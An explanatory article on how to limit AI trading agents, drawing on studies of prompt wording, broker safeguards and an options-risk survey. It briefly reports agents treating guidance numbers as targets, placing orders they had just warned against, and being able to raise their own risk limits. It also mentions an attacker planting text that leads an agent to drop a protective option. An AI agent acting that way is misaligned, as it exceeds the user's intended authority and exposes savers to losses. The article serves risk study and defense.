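| Loss limit | If the account falls 10% from its peak, stop buying and ask me. | How much loss is acceptable? |
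| Review | Report to me on the first of each month. Stop buying on July 1 unless I renew this. | What if her plans change? |

The threshold is twice the trading cost because an agent tends to act on signals it has overestimated. Halving the estimates, as the agent had to do in the earlier example with random errors, has the same effect. The turnover limit allows forty purchases of $500, close to the 45 trades a year that paid off when the agent's estimates of its edges were accurate. At 10 to 20 basis points per round trip, forty trades would cost $20 to $40. That leaves too little for a data subscription at $30 a month.

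The rules in the mandate also have to work together. Each position that hits its 8% exit loses $40, so it would take about 25 of those losses to reach the 10% limit. But if she let the agent keep the whole account in stocks, ordinary market moves alone would reach the limit in roughly four months on average, assuming 20% annual volatility and normally distributed moves. She would then get an alarm with no information about how the agent was trading.

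The mandate still doesn't specify which share to buy if two companies raise their forecasts and the agent has room for only one. It also can't ensure that the signal has any predictive value. But a conventional program could check nearly every line of the mandate. The model is needed mainly to read the company's announcement and judge how much the share might gain. For each limit, then, the saver can choose between asking the model to obey it and having other software enforce it.

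### Numbers that turn into targets

DX Research Group's records are the best evidence on what happens when a limit exists only in a prompt. Before the memecoin event, the group revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks. In one revision, Barton and colleagues tried to slow the agents down by giving each of the five activity settings a minimum share of calls on which the agent should wait. They meant these numbers as loose guidance, but the agents treated them as targets, and a higher setting no longer reliably led to more trading. Agents on the highest setting traded on 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% on the middle setting and 12.9% on the second highest.

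After the developers replaced the numbers with comparative wording, the settings returned to their intended order. In the live event, the share of calls that led to a trade ranged from 2.8% on the lowest setting to 16.8% on the highest.

The agents that treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target would probably treat "at most $500" as one too, and buy exactly $500 each time. That does no harm here, because the saver would accept a $500 position. Users should choose limits they would be content for the agent to reach every time.

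An instruction's position in the prompt also matters. Agents cited the fee warning in 3% of reasoning traces before it moved to the top of the prompt and in 74% afterwards. Owners' high-priority instructions were supposed to override the general guidance on pacing, but they came after it in the prompt. In 68.6% of decisions to wait, the agent still held back because of the earlier guidance. The developers fixed this by putting the exceptions before the pacing rule.

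Another test involved a coin called DOGPANTS, which was about to be eliminated. Its price crashed, but anyone who still held it would receive a payout. The prompt described the crash first, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The developers then rewrote the passage to begin with the payout, without telling agents what to do. In the affected test group, the share of agents' money that was invested later rose from 42.9% to 78%.

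The developers found these problems by replaying 3,000 recorded situations with different prompts. A saver can't do that, and on most platforms she can't even see where her instructions appear in the full prompt.

### When the text and the settings disagree

Both of the group's platforms let users write a strategy and adjust five settings, so a user's text could contradict her settings. Barton and colleagues report that such conflicts had opposite outcomes on the two platforms. In the memecoin event, the activity setting largely prevailed. Agents on the lowest setting traded on 1.51% of calls, or 3.95% if the owner's text pressed them to trade, which was still far below the rate on the highest setting. On the second platform the text prevailed, and agents whose strategies called for frequent trading traded well above the frequency their users had set.

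The developers' wording alone doesn't explain either outcome. In the memecoin prompt, an owner's high-priority instructions ranked above the settings, yet the settings still held trading down. Barton and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately choose which takes priority, because users take a setting as a promise. Until they do, the saver is safest if her written instructions and her settings agree.

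Written numbers did work in one important case, leverage. When users on the second platform named a leverage, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.84. The risk setting had a weaker effect, and each of its five levels added about 0.4 to leverage. Agents seem to follow a number more reliably when they can copy it straight into an order than when they have to apply it across hundreds of decisions, as with how often to wait.

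### Making the agent state the risk

On the second platform, the group's prompts required agents to calculate, before trading, how far the price could move without triggering liquidation. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the calls that opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as agents that didn't. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

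The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Position sizes didn't change, which is more telling because it means an agent can write an accurate warning and still place the order it warned about.

The evidence that wording helps is weaker. In one of Barton and colleagues' internal comparisons, a prompt that urged restraint without giving numbers scored slightly better than the other prompts. They call the result provisional because they have had to withdraw similar ones before.

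### A stop and a target on every order

The same agents did better when software closed their positions for them. Barton and colleagues tested a *bracket*, a pair of orders that closes each new position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. In a paired comparison across 6,400 positions, the bracket improved the result by an average of 39 basis points, or about $20 on a $5,000 position. Roughly 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without those positions, the average improvement was 17 basis points.

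None of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet of agents profitable. Eleven improved on what the agents had done, but the best still lost 9.5 basis points per position, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

A bracket, like the exit rule in the earlier example, can't make up for the lack of an edge. If the agent has no edge, the price reaches the 2% loss twice as often as the 4% gain, so the agent only breaks even before fees. By the same reasoning, some of the 39 basis points must depend on how prices happened to move in those seven weeks. In a market where falling prices usually bounced back, the same stops would have sold near the bottom. The protection against very large losses is more dependable than the average gain.

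A bracket also has to be in place to protect a position. During one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend that the system open each position and place its protective orders in a single step, so that the agent can't do one without the other.

### What each cap misses

A limit helps even when nobody knows why an agent is biased, but no single kind covers every risk. The table shows five common limits, each applied separately to a $10,000 account.

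| Limit | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| At most $500 per order | Twenty orders put the whole account into one stock. |
| No borrowing | The whole account goes into one memecoin. |
| Stop for the day after a 2% loss | Twenty such days in a row take 33% of the account. |
| At most two round trips a day | If each one uses the whole account and costs 0.1%, costs take 40% in a year. |
| Sell everything after a 10% fall | The price opens 30% lower, and nobody could have sold in between. |

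Preventing most of these failures takes a second limit. A cap on the total held in one company stops the agent from building up a large position through small orders, and a yearly limit on costs covers slow losses that never trigger a daily limit.

Badly designed caps can also do harm. If a limit on the number of trades counts sales, an agent that has used up its trades can't get out of a falling position. Such limits should apply only to orders that open or enlarge a position. A cap can also be set too high to limit anything. In the memecoin event, owners could set the largest permitted trade anywhere from 5% to 100% of the account, and a 100% cap lets the agent put the whole account into one trade.

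### Limits that brokers offer

Brokers differ a good deal in which of these limits they enforce. Robinhood's main one is the separate account, though an agent can still read the details of all the customer's accounts, according to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*. In its May announcement, Robinhood also introduced a credit card for agents, on which customers can set a monthly spending limit. The announcement lists no similar limit on turnover or losses for the trading account.

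Webull's documentation for Singapore describes a default cap of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order. Users can lower the cap, restrict the agent to a list of approved stocks or turn off trading. But the default would let the saver's agent spend her entire account on one order, and the documentation lists no cap on daily losses or on the number of trades.

The futures broker NinjaTrader has the most complete set of limits, though so far only in a test version with simulated money. Its *Safety & Disclosures* describes caps on total exposure and on the volume traded in each session, which apply only to the agent. The account can also have daily and weekly loss limits and a maximum drawdown. But the agent has a tool that can change the account's risk settings. The user can have her AI software ask for confirmation before the agent uses that tool, and she should, because a limit doesn't reliably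 constrain an agent that can raise it.

Other brokers have similar gaps in their safeguards. According to *Best Brokers for AI Trading Agents in 2026*, Moomoo lets an agent trade in the customer's main account, and tastytrade requires a trial run of every order but lets the agent clear that check itself.

The brokers all leave the losses with the customer. Robinhood warns that agents can "misinterpret instructions" and states that it doesn't supervise or audit them. On its support page, *Trading with your agent*, it tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs, including trades they never saw in advance. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* found a similar message at Webull, Public and SoFi. A broker that isn't liable for a misread instruction has less reason to build limits that would catch one.

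### One missing line in an options order

Options show most clearly why a cap on size can fail. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys another at $95 for protection, collecting $1 a share overall. If the stock becomes worthless, the agent has to buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so it loses $5 a share less the $1 it collected, or $400 in total. If it had sold only the first put, also for $1 a share, it would lose $9,900, almost the saver's whole account, on an order for a single contract.

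Wang and Saxena (2026) use this example in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, a survey of 26 systems that let language models trade options. They worry mainly about an attacker who plants text describing the protective put as a waste of money. A loose goal could lead to the same order without an attacker. An agent told to maximise income has a reason to leave out the put, because it costs money and usually expires unused.

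They scored each system on its published documents and code.

| What the system does | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade with no compulsory human approval | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach a loss with no upper limit | 13 of 26 |
| Requires human approval of every order, however the user configures it | 3 of 26 |
| Enforces a limit outside the model before an order goes out | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
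| Calculates the largest possible loss and enforces a limit on it | 4 of the 22 |

Six of the eight systems from brokers could reach unlimited losses. Four of the 13 systems with that problem enforced a cap on order size, but a cap doesn't help when a small order can lose many times its price. Webull's code contained limits on size and value, but its checks on options orders never used them. Two little-known open-source projects had the most safeguards, with eight each, while no broker's system had more than three.

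These figures describe what the developers documented, so a broker may have protections that it hasn't published. One person did the initial scoring, with a language model's help on later systems, and some of the judgments were close. Brokers also change their rules quickly. The survey lists Interactive Brokers as requiring approval for every order, but the company now offers a way to bypass that requirement.

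Still, the recommendation is sound regardless of the exact counts. The broker can calculate the worst possible loss on a defined options order before accepting it, and reject the order if that loss is too large, without knowing what the user meant or what the agent had read. Robinhood and the broker Alpaca already refuse options orders that leave the seller uncovered.

### Inside the limits but outside the intent

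American regulators have described the problem but have not yet written rules for it. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) warned that AI agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority," and that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors. It suggested that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to track and restrict what agents do. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, added in a January post that agents lack the tacit knowledge human employees have. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he lists trade execution among the uses firms are exploring.

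Neither document creates new requirements, and both address brokerage firms that use agents, not customers who connect their own. Eight members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions in June about customers trading through their own agents, according to Finder.

FINRA's phrase "actual or intended" covers two failures that need different remedies. If the saver's mandate forbids options and the agent tries to buy one, the broker's software can reject the order. If the agent puts $500 into each of ten chip makers, every order is within her limits, though she may have pictured ten different industries. The software can't enforce an intention she didn't write down, so she would have to notice the pattern herself, in a monthly report or when the agent asks her to approve a purchase.

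### Approving every trade

Approving each trade gives the saver a chance to catch such mistakes before they cost her money. Under her mandate, approving 40 purchases at two minutes each would take 80 minutes a year. If the agent traded on all 1,000 signals in the earlier example, approving the trades would take her more than 33 hours. At $20 an hour, her time would be worth $667, or nearly 7% of her account.

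Requiring approval takes time, and it can also fail to stop a dangerous order. After thirty sensible requests, she may well approve the next one without reading it. Even if she reads it carefully, she can miss the danger, because the put order without its protection looks like a routine sale that brings in money. In the survey, all three systems that always required approval could still incur unlimited losses.

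An investor should require approval only for purchases and let orders that limit losses go through automatically, because waiting for approval is riskier when a price is already falling.

Interactive Brokers uses approval as a trial period. When it opened its accounts to Claude in June, customers had to approve every order (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*). Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* now describes an autonomous mode for customers who have approved at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks. In this mode the agent trades without approval, but only in a separately funded part of the account that can't borrow. Ten trades show almost nothing about whether an agent has an edge, but they may be enough to show that it has misunderstood an instruction, provided the customer reads them.

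Another approach is to ask for approval only when an order looks dangerous. Barton and colleagues tested a program that read each order after the agent wrote it and flagged the riskiest tenth. It caught 71 of the 205 positions that later ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a simpler method based on figures such as leverage and volatility. About eight of every nine flagged orders were false alarms, so someone who trades often would soon learn to ignore the flags. If an agent makes forty purchases a year, flagging one order in ten would produce about four approval requests, few enough for its owner to read each one properly.
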